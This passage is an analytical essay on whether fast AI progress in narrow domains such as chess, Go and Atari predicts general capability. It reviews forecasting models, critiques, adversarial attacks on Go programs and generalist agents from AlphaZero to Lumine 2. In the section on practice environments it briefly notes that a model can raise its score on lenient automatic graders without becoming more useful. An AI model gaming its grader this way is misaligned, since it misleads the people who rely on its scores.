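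The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. In a simple calculation where people do all the research, effective compute grows about threefold a year and crossing the gap takes 8 years. A more careful version gives 12 years. Letting AI take over part of the research and of the wider economy cuts this to 5 years. When Davidson varies all the uncertain inputs, the median is about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

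In the hundred-domain example, the 20th domain crosses about 7 years before the mean date and the last one about 20 years after it, so getting from 20% to 100% takes 27 years. For that to take 3 years, the standard deviation of the crossing dates would have to be about 0.9 years instead of 8. Davidson's tasks still differ 10,000-fold in difficulty, but their crossing dates are close together because the inputs grow so fast.

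The size of the gap is the weak point, since Davidson calls his evidence for it only weakly informative. The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary. He rejects 5% because a single success, such as self-driving cars, could account for it. His framework also assumes that scaling up existing methods will eventually cover every task. If one essential task needs a new idea, the final stretch could take much longer than in his model.

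### AI as a collection of services

Davidson notes that his fully capable AI could be one system or many narrow ones working together, and that his model fits the second reading better. Eric Drexler developed that second picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects general AI to be a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One of those jobs is developing new services. The collection as a whole would have general capability, and no single agent would need to have it.

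On Drexler's view, the average across domains, or the share of tasks covered, is a natural measure of progress. Someone who wants a translation doesn't have to wait for a service that can run a kitchen. But if a project needs twenty services in a row, the worst of them can ruin the result. His picture therefore implies that capability rises gradually for separate jobs, while weak services can still hold back long ones. Narrow crossings are also more directly relevant than they would be if general capability came from one shared ability, since each crossing adds a service that people can use.

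### Does the last missing skill cause a jump?

AI Impacts discusses whether uneven skills lead to sudden change, using the example of self-driving cars that notice bicycles far better than people do. If the cars' weakest skill delays their arrival, cyclists' safety might jump when the cars come into use.

AI Impacts has two replies to the argument that uneven skills will cause a large jump in capability. First, one kind of process often replaces another, so if uneven skills regularly caused large jumps, such jumps should be common in the history of technology. It finds few that amount to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Second, machines needn't replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so driverless cars won't suddenly improve navigation. AI Impacts concedes that some machine strengths are hard to combine with human skills. A computer that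 reacts quickly but drives badly can't give its reaction speed to a human driver.

The second reply is more convincing, and Kremer's formula shows why. In a team that assigns each task to whoever does it best, AI raises output each time it surpasses people at another task, and people still do the tasks it fails at. Progress then follows AI's average skill much more closely than its weakest. The reply is less convincing when few tasks are left for people. Once machines do 99% of the work almost instantly, the overall pace depends on the person doing the rest, and automating that last task can speed up the whole process. Gains are therefore gradual early on, while AI is helping people, but could still be steep near the end.

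### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI researchers forecast that machines will be able to do all tasks decades before they can do all occupations, which is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

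An occupation is either a large task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. A spread of crossing dates therefore can't explain why the date given for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. The order of the questions might explain it. The second group had first considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last automated, and this may have made them think about the hardest cases. People who hear "every task" may picture a typical task and give something closer to an average date. In the hundred-domain example, switching from the hardest domain to the average moves the answer by 20 years on its own.

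The forecasts were also unstable. The previous year's survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so in one year the dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when general AI will arrive to different definitions. But the definitions in this survey are nearly the same and the answers still differ by decades, so neither date is good evidence about how far apart the first and last crossings will be.

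## Did narrow successes depend on features most domains lack?

Any forecast from narrow crossings assumes that general capability resembles chess, Go or image classification in whatever set their pace. Many critics reject this assumption because those domains have features that make them unusually easy for machines, such as fixed rules, a perfect simulator or an automatic score. These features are called domain-specific structure. The argument is:

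1. AI crossed certain domains quickly because they had domain-specific structure.
2. Most valuable work lacks that structure.
3. So the speed of those crossings doesn't tell us how fast AI will cross the rest.

To show that general progress will be slow, a critic would also have to show that nothing else can make up for the missing structure.

### Go, driving and running a business

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) puts Go in a small class of games in which two opponents take turns, with no chance or hidden information. Driving has some of Go's advantages, and running a business has almost none.

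| Feature | Go | Driving | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Yes | No: hazards and other drivers' intentions are hidden | No: rivals' plans and customers' wishes are hidden |
| Fixed rules | Yes | Partly: traffic law is stable, people's behaviour less so | No: laws, rivals and tastes change |
| Simulator | Perfect and cheap | Approximate | None that reliably predicts a market |
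| Automatic score | Win or loss | Partial: software can count collisions but not easily judge caution | Profit, mixed with luck |
| Practice | Millions of games | Cheap in simulation, costly and dangerous on roads | A few real attempts |
| Feedback | Within one short game | Quick for most errors, but serious crashes are rare | Months or years |

Driving took longer than Go, as the argument implies it would. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists forecasts by newspapers, Elon Musk and several carmakers that self-driving cars would arrive by about 2020, none of which came true.

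Missing structure is only one possible cause. A driverless car has to be safe almost all the time before anyone will use it, while a Go program only has to win most of its games. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) also says that people replace physical equipment slowly, and he expected many of the ordinary cars on sale in 2017 to still be on the road in 2040. Slow replacement delays the use of self-driving cars, so low use is weak evidence of how well they drive.

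### The first-step fallacy

An older version of the objection, which doesn't mention particular features, dates from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success puts researchers on a path to their final goal. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares this belief to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. Mitchell quotes a similar analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, in which people treat the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards landing on the moon.

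The first fallacy Mitchell identifies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are descriptions of Deep Blue, Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger. She thinks people keep overlooking one obstacle, common sense. The early record supports her caution. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

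But her examples turned out very differently. People had called both Deep Blue and GPT-3 first steps. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside similar games, while GPT-3 was a direct ancestor of the much more general GPT-4 and GPT-5. The fallacy is a good reason not to trust claims that a system is a first step, but we can't use it to tell which successes lead further.

### Performance, competence and bought skill

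Brooks points out that people routinely infer one ability from another. If someone tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone could eat one. Image-labelling software in 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question. Brooks says that assuming the software has that wider knowledge confuses performance with competence. Like Legg and Hutter, he notes that a change in the rules would defeat Deep Blue, and he says the same of AlphaGo.

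*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why skill at one task is evidence of general ability in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that also work elsewhere. Developers can instead give a machine skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

His extreme example is a program that stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else.

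Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. A system counts as more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience, or on tasks that differ more from those it has already met.

OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, does badly by this standard. It trained on 45,000 years of play, roughly 40,000 times as much as a professional with 10,000 hours of practice. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

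A crossing that was quick in calendar time may only mean that a company could generate thousands of years of practice in a few months. A system that needed as much practice would take far longer in a domain where practice is slow or expensive.

### A test that developers can't easily prepare for

Chollet designed the ARC series of tests to measure learning on unfamiliar tasks, and introduced the latest, ARC-AGI-3, in March (Chollet, 2026). Its small turn-based games come without instructions and require only basic concepts that people acquire very early, such as objects and their movements. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of just 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

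By September GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of the games when the software preserved the model's reasoning. ARC Prize found that in that setup it used fewer actions than the median successful player from the general public on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

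Astra needed less trial and error than most people to work out rules that nobody had explained to it. Brooks's point about changed rules therefore no longer holds for the best models, at least in small games.

The result is limited because the count covers only actions taken during the test. Chollet's definition also includes earlier experience, and a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so Astra's success is good evidence that one system can learn many structured domains, but little evidence about domains without that structure.

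### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Go programs had serious weaknesses even after they passed the best humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each one practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. The most successful one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect.

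The Go program KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and 64 are enough to make it superhuman. An attacker, a program trained to beat KataGo, won about 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions and 72% when it examined 10 million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting a mistake KataGo makes. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five programs besides KataGo that are vulnerable to it, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

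KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker completely, until Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained the attacker further and brought its win rate back to 92%. They then trained new attackers against stronger versions of KataGo and tried two other defences.

| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
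|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The 81% and 42% figures come from different attackers. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, but variants of the ring attack still beat it.

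*ResTNet* (2024) combines both types of network and substantially reduces the ring attack's average success rate, which had been about 70%. But KataGo's earlier defence also worked well against a known attacker, so the harder test is to train a new attacker against the improved program.

The contest isn't entirely fair to KataGo, because no human player has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of them for millions of games. People might have strange weaknesses too. But a beginner can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many examples.

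AI has crossed the human range in Go if we judge programs by their results against the best humans, but not completely if we judge them by their worst play. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected weaknesses to be relatively easy to fix there, since each player has few possible moves and programs already train against an opponent. In work where a rare mistake has serious consequences, AI could beat people on average long before it is reliable enough to replace them.

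### Built-in knowledge and the Bitter Lesson

DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, learned Go from scratch without human knowledge. Marcus replies that its programmers built in the rules, the layout of the board and a method for searching possible moves. They also used the board's symmetries and convolution, a network design that recognises the same pattern wherever it appears. In Marcus's view, success with these built-in features justifies expecting success in similar games, but with less confidence as tasks become less similar.

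Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the history of AI. Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends building in only methods that can discover the world's complexity.

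The Go programs partly support Marcus. AlphaGo learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero didn't and easily beat it. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a Go program could match AlphaGo Zero, with similar training time, without convolution or an equivalent. Tseng and colleagues tested a different type of network in a Go program with no convolutional core. It came close to superhuman strength, though it had to examine 32,768 positions per move. It is weaker than AlphaGo Zero, so it doesn't prove Marcus wrong, but convolution is less essential than it looked.

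Sutton's argument answers Marcus better than it answers the objection from structure. A program can be built with almost no knowledge of Go and still depend on a perfect simulator of the game for its millions of practice games. The learning method may be general even if the conditions that let it turn computation into skill are rare. For example, computing power alone cannot reveal how customers would have reacted to a product that nobody sold.

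### Which features matter most?

AI has already succeeded without several of the features in the comparison of Go and driving. Marcus notes that the program DeepStack succeeded at poker, where players hide their cards, and that DeepMind's Atari system learned video games without being given the rules. Image classifiers learned from a large collection of labelled photographs, without a simulator, and still progressed quickly. But each of these systems had plenty of practice material and an easy way to score its answers.

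In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says he thinks the crucial feature is that answers can be scored. He starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but seconds to check. Other claims are easy to make but hard to check. Testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, for example, would take years.

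Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By verifiable he means that:

- people agree on what counts as a good answer;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a machine can check many at once;
- the check closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank answers by how good they are.

The reasoning is that a neural network improves by adjusting itself after scored attempts, so it learns faster when accurate scores are easy to obtain. Willison (2025) quotes a similar account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who asks whether a system can restart a task, attempt it many times and receive a reward for success.

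This mechanism is plausible, but Wei's main historical evidence is weaker than it seems. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that they were easy to verify. He also says that hard-to-verify tests rarely become popular. If so, researchers would see mostly verifiable successes even if AI were improving equally fast at everything else.

The word "proportional" is also too strong, because nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability. Go was as easy to score in 1987 as in 2017, so verifiability can't explain why programs passed the best humans when they did. Verifiability is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks of similar difficulty.

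### Can developers build the missing structure?

Domains that lack these features can gain them. Wei notes that an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests does much the same for a program. If developers can build simulators and graders for ordinary work, the argument's second premise, that most domains lack such features, becomes less true every year.

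Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI needs practice to become good at a task, and that for most jobs there is plenty of writing about the work but little record of people doing it. Training a model to run a company from business books would be like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

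Reed also describes how slowly developers build practice environments. Mechanize, a company that makes them, reports that one engineer spends a week on each, to fix a single failure in a current model. Many engineers can work in parallel, so this pace could still be enough to cover a whole economy. As an invented example, suppose there were 1,000 occupations and each needed 1,000 environments. Building them would take one engineer a million weeks, or about 20,000 years, but 5,000 engineers could finish in 4 years. AI could shorten the job by writing some of the environments itself.

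More seriously, the grader may reward the wrong thing, even in programming, where checking is relatively easy. According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. A model could therefore keep improving its score without becoming much more useful.

Reed thinks an accurate simulator is impossible even in principle for some work. Whether a product is good depends on the choices of millions of buyers, and those choices don't exist until the product is on sale, so AI systems would have to learn from real use. Running more copies would provide more examples at once, but if each decision takes a year to show results, ten successive rounds of learning would still take ten years.

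Reed overstates how much this limits AI. People learn to run a company by applying what they learned elsewhere, without first founding thousands of companies, and a model that can do the same needs less practice in each new job. In May 2026 Reed saw no convincing evidence that training on practice tasks generalised in this way. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 four months later is some evidence that models can handle unfamiliar tasks. However, it doesn't show which part of their training was responsible, and small games are much easier to learn from than markets.

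### How much should we discount narrow crossings?

How much we discount fast progress in narrow domains such as Go and image classification should depend on the kind of work we are forecasting. That progress remains relevant to tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably, even if the tasks look nothing like games. It is very weak evidence about tasks whose results are slow, disputed or hard to measure. Many jobs contain both kinds of task, so AI could quickly learn to write a company's software and still be slow to learn which software the company should sell.

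The slow crossings in chess and Go don't necessarily mean that less structured work will take even longer. Both games had nearly every helpful feature and still took decades, but early programs couldn't use much of this structure. Unlimited practice doesn't help a program that doesn't learn, and a perfect simulator is of limited use on a slow computer. Much of the 49 years in chess went into waiting for better hardware and methods, which developers starting on a new domain today already have.

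AI's average capability could therefore rise a lot through progress only on tasks whose results can be checked. Its weakest abilities will probably be in the tasks that are hardest to check, and past progress in games is almost no help in predicting progress on those.

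## What did AlphaZero, MuZero, Agent57 and Gato show about generality?

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played a single game. Between 2017 and 2022, DeepMind published four systems with a much wider range. AlphaZero mastered three board games, MuZero added dozens of video games, Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, and Gato performed hundreds of tasks with one neural network. If one method or one trained system can work in many domains, progress in narrow domains looks much more relevant to general capability, meaning a shared ability behind performance in many domains.

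### What exactly is general?

People have called all of these systems general, but the word can mean that developers reuse any of the following:

- A learning algorithm. Developers apply the same procedure to each new task, but they adjust its settings and train a new network from scratch. Settings are choices that developers make before training, such as the size of the network.
- A learning algorithm together with its settings. Developers still train a new network for each task, but nobody has to work out how to configure it.
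- A trained network. The same network performs many tasks, so what it learned from one can help directly with another.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Gato, points out that researchers had usually kept the same network design and settings across tasks but trained different weights (the numbers a network learns) for each one.

| System | Tasks | Same settings? | One trained network? |
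|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | 3 board games | Almost | No |
| MuZero (2019) | 3 board games, 57 Atari games | Only within each group | No |
| Agent57 (2020) | 57 Atari games | Yes | No |
| Gato (2022) | 604 varied tasks | Yes | Yes |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | More than 150 control tasks | Yes | No |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | 3D video games | Yes | Yes |
| Lumine 2 (2026) | More than 134 video games | Yes | Yes |

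### AlphaZero: the same method for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of three steps:

1. Search. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. The program then explores 800 simulated lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
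2. Self-play. The program chooses moves for both sides using π until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training. The program adjusts the network to reduce its error on these games, then uses the adjusted network to play more games.

The error is

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third penalizes large network weights, θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty. The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training teaches the network to choose those moves without searching, which gives the next search a better starting point.

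| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo, 2016 version |
| Training time to overtake it | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Full training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

After full training, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

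Stockfish relied on hand-written measures of features such as king safety and pawn structure, a book of openings and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero used none of these, and it dropped AlphaGo Zero's use of the Go board's symmetries, which chess and shogi lack. It still had the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The network's design also matched the grid of the board. Silver and colleagues used the same search settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise that encourages varied play, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

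Learning one game did not speed up learning another, because each network started from random weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. But DeepMind's researchers saved time by not having to develop a new method for chess or shogi, and they published results for both games about two months after AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero's four hours of chess training aren't directly comparable with the 49 years that AI took to cross the human range in chess, because they exclude the earlier work on methods and hardware. The training run also used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. One chip would have needed about five years to generate all the chess games and 19 years for Go. Programs had already beaten human champions in chess, shogi and Go, so AlphaZero didn't cross the human range in a new domain. It did show how quickly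 a finished method can repeat a crossing that originally took decades.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a model that MuZero learns from experience. The model has three parts:

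- One part turns recent observations, such as the board or screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The last takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising and how well the game will go.

MuZero can search through imagined sequences of actions by applying the second part repeatedly. Training compares MuZero's predictions up to five steps ahead with the rewards it received and with the results of its searches. The hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score, such as scenery in a video game, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board or screen.

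MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even when searches lasted ten seconds instead of the tenth of a second used in training. Longer searches helped much less in 57 Atari games from an early home console, where the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulated lines per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the learned model was less accurate in those games.

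MuZero partly answers the objection that successes in games depend on a perfect simulator, because it doesn't need one for planning. It still needs one for practice, though. The real game program applied the rules to every move MuZero actually made and supplied the score and the legal moves in the current position. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. Its developers also designed separate ways to represent each board game's positions and moves, and changed several settings between the board games and Atari.

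Like AlphaZero, MuZero used a separate network for each game, so nothing it learned in one game carried over to the next. Its Atari results were also very uneven. It set a record for the average score, but it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where human testers averaged 4,753 points, and did worse than random play in *Skiing*.

### Agent57: passing the benchmark on every game

A player of *Montezuma's Revenge* may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points gets almost no feedback. *Skiing* adds five seconds for each missed gate but gives the total only at the end of the run, so the program has to work out which of its many earlier actions were mistakes.

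*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) dealt with both problems by training 32 policies, or ways of playing, for each game. Each policy maximises the game's score plus β times a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A policy with a high β explores, and one with β = 0 only seeks points.

The policies also differ in γ, the discount factor, which sets how much they value later rewards. A reward that arrives n steps later counts for γⁿ of its value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth 0.004% of an immediate one, so a penalty at the bottom of the ski slope hardly affects choices at the top. With γ = 0.9999, the same reward is worth about 90%.

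A controller chooses one policy at the start of each game, usually one that has scored well recently, and occasionally tries others at random. In *Skiing* it soon settled on a high γ, which gives distant rewards more weight. In several other games it began with policies that explore and later moved to policies that seek points. Developers therefore no longer had to set the balance between exploration and points, or between near and distant rewards, for each game.

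The comparison with MuZero depends heavily on how general performance is defined. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the human testers' level is 100%.

| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median score | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Score at the 5th percentile of games | 0.03% | 117% |
| Games above the human benchmark | 51 | 57 |

MuZero is better on average, but Agent57 is much better on the hardest games. Those games also took far more practice. Agent57 passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play at normal speed, but *Skiing* took 78 billion frames, or 41 years. DeepMind's DQN had reached human level on many Atari games by 2015, but researchers took another five years to pass the benchmark on every game with one algorithm.

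The Atari human benchmark is well below the level of the best humans, so beating it in all 57 games doesn't mean surpassing the best players, as programs did in chess. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may understate what people can do, and that all programs at the time were far from optimal play in some games.

The researchers also knew all 57 games in advance, and designed Agent57 around the ones that had defeated earlier programs. For example, they found that an older program could pass the benchmark in *Skiing* with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9999, but that using this value for every game made the program unstable in others. Agent57's success on the 57 games is therefore weaker evidence that it would succeed on a new game than if the researchers had not known the games beforehand. Agent57 also trained separately on each game, so nothing it learned in one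 carried over to another.

Later work reduced the amount of practice needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent called MEME, which scored about 41,000 in the game *Alien* after 200 million frames. Agent57 scored 3,100 after a billion frames, though it eventually reached 253,000 after 90 billion. Dividing Agent57's 78 billion frames by the 200 in the title gives about 390 million, or 75 days of play. That is still a lot of practice for an Atari game, but the improvement came in two and a half years.

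### DreamerV3: one configuration for more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3 is a better test of whether one set of settings works in an unfamiliar domain. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) used the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight groups, from Atari to simulated robot control. DreamerV3 usually beat methods that specialists had tuned for one group.

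DreamerV3 has three networks. A world model predicts the results of actions, a critic estimates how good those results are, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic train on sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates, which reduces the need for real experience.

Much of the work went into making the algorithm cope with different scales. One game may give a single point for success and another a million, and settings that suit one may fail in the other. DreamerV3 therefore compresses the quantities it has to predict with the function

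symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000,000 into about 13.8. A similar adjustment to total rewards lets developers keep the same amount of exploration in every task.

The hardest test was to find diamonds in *Minecraft*, where each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. The player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the earlier preprint by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), says they used the default settings because training took too long for extensive tuning. Every copy they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, which took nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier system had used 720 processors for nine days, as well as recordings of human play. Hafner and colleagues did make one part of the game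 easier by reducing how long the player must hold down a key to break a block.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples or settings chosen for the game. However, it started each task with an untrained network, so experience with Atari didn't help it. Hafner and colleagues left developing a single world model for all domains to future work. In October 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* still presented reusable knowledge about objects and physics as a goal for the field.

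### Gato: many tasks in one network

Gato converts text, images, robot joint positions and button presses into sequences of numbers and learns to predict what comes next. It is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. With the same 1.2 billion weights, it can caption a picture, play an Atari game or move a robot arm.

Gato learned to act by imitating recordings of specialist programs, most of which had learned a single task by trial and error. Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes in which the specialist reached at least 80% of its best sustained score. In tests, they began each control task by showing Gato part of a successful demonstration.

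Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist 100%. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it on 44, so at this size Gato's breadth appears to have reduced its performance. Reed and colleagues had kept the network small enough to control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger one to do better.

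Gato used one network for many tasks, but it could learn a control task only after somebody had trained a specialist agent or recorded demonstrations. It therefore provides little evidence about how quickly AI can learn a domain that no machine has mastered.

To test whether Gato's training transferred to new tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data for a smaller version of the model. They then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared its performance with that of networks that had different earlier training.

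| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data together helped most; text and images alone didn't help |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All data together helped most; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Other tasks in the same environment were enough; text and images alone also helped |
| Atari *Boxing* | None helped, and an untrained network did better |

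The best result came from a real robot arm. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and researchers then gave it 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Earlier training clearly helped, but the new task used the same arm and nearly the same movements. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato didn't yet fully benefit from sharing one network.

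### Playing games that were not in the training data

Newer agents start from foundation models, which already contain a lot of knowledge about games and everyday objects. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on a small version of the Gemini model and trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. The agent takes the screen image as input and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would.

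The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on two games that weren't part of its game training: *ASKA*, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, and *Minecraft*, with 50 tasks and 15 starting worlds for each. SIMA 2 could carry out non-trivial tasks in these games, whereas earlier agents trained from scratch had largely failed outside their training environments. Its results in *Minecraft* are easier to explain, because Gemini's training data presumably included a lot about the game.

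SIMA 2 can also practise in a new world without the kind of built-in score that AlphaZero and Agent57 depended on. One model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model judges the results. The agent can learn well only if those judgements are accurate.

Claudel (2026), in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*, reports that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon completed *Minecraft* together in 27 hours without human help. They died 605 times and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. The game was in easy mode, and the agents neither saw the screen nor pressed keys, so the experiment tested planning and programming more than perception or quick reactions.

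*Lumine 2* (2026), published in December, describes an agent that works from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. It trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, starting from a pretrained model that Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, identifies as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The agent finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, compared with about 27.3 hours for the average player. People may play slowly for pleasure, so the times aren't a clean comparison of skill.

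Its results on unseen material matter more here. Lumine 2 completed *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* that wasn't in its training data. This is a fairly small step, because an expansion shares most of its controls and mechanics with the original. Lumine 2 also made hours of meaningful progress in wholly unseen games such as *Honkai: Star Rail*, a weaker result on a harder test. The researchers found that its recurring failures now came mainly from memory and learning during play, and no longer from controlling the character.

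### How long would a new domain take?

A rough formula helps to separate what a general algorithm speeds up from what it leaves unchanged:

crossing time ≈ D + N × t / C

D is the time people need to develop or adapt a method. N is the number of practice attempts the method needs, t is how long each attempt takes, and C is how many can run at once. An algorithm that works in a new domain without adjustment makes D small, but it doesn't necessarily change N, t or C.

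AlphaZero generated about 1,360 games of chess a second, so its 44 million training games took about nine hours. If each attempt took a day, as it might in a laboratory, and 1,000 laboratories worked in parallel, 44 million attempts would take about 120 years. An algorithm that needed 200 times fewer attempts, as MEME did in Atari, would reduce that to about seven months. In domains where practice is slow, progress in learning from fewer attempts therefore matters much more than being able to reuse an algorithm. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that attempts can run in parallel without waiting for each other's results.

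General algorithms can also bring crossing dates closer together. When a method works in one domain where practice is easy to generate and the score is clear, developers can try it in all other such domains within months. Average capability across those domains could then rise abruptly. But even among Atari games, which are much more alike than the kinds of work humans do, the last one took about 16 times as much practice as the first 51, so the weakest domain could stay far behind the average.

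When forecasters compile a reference class of fast learning, AlphaZero's success in chess, shogi and Go should count as little more than one case, because one method produced all three results in domains with nearly the same structure.

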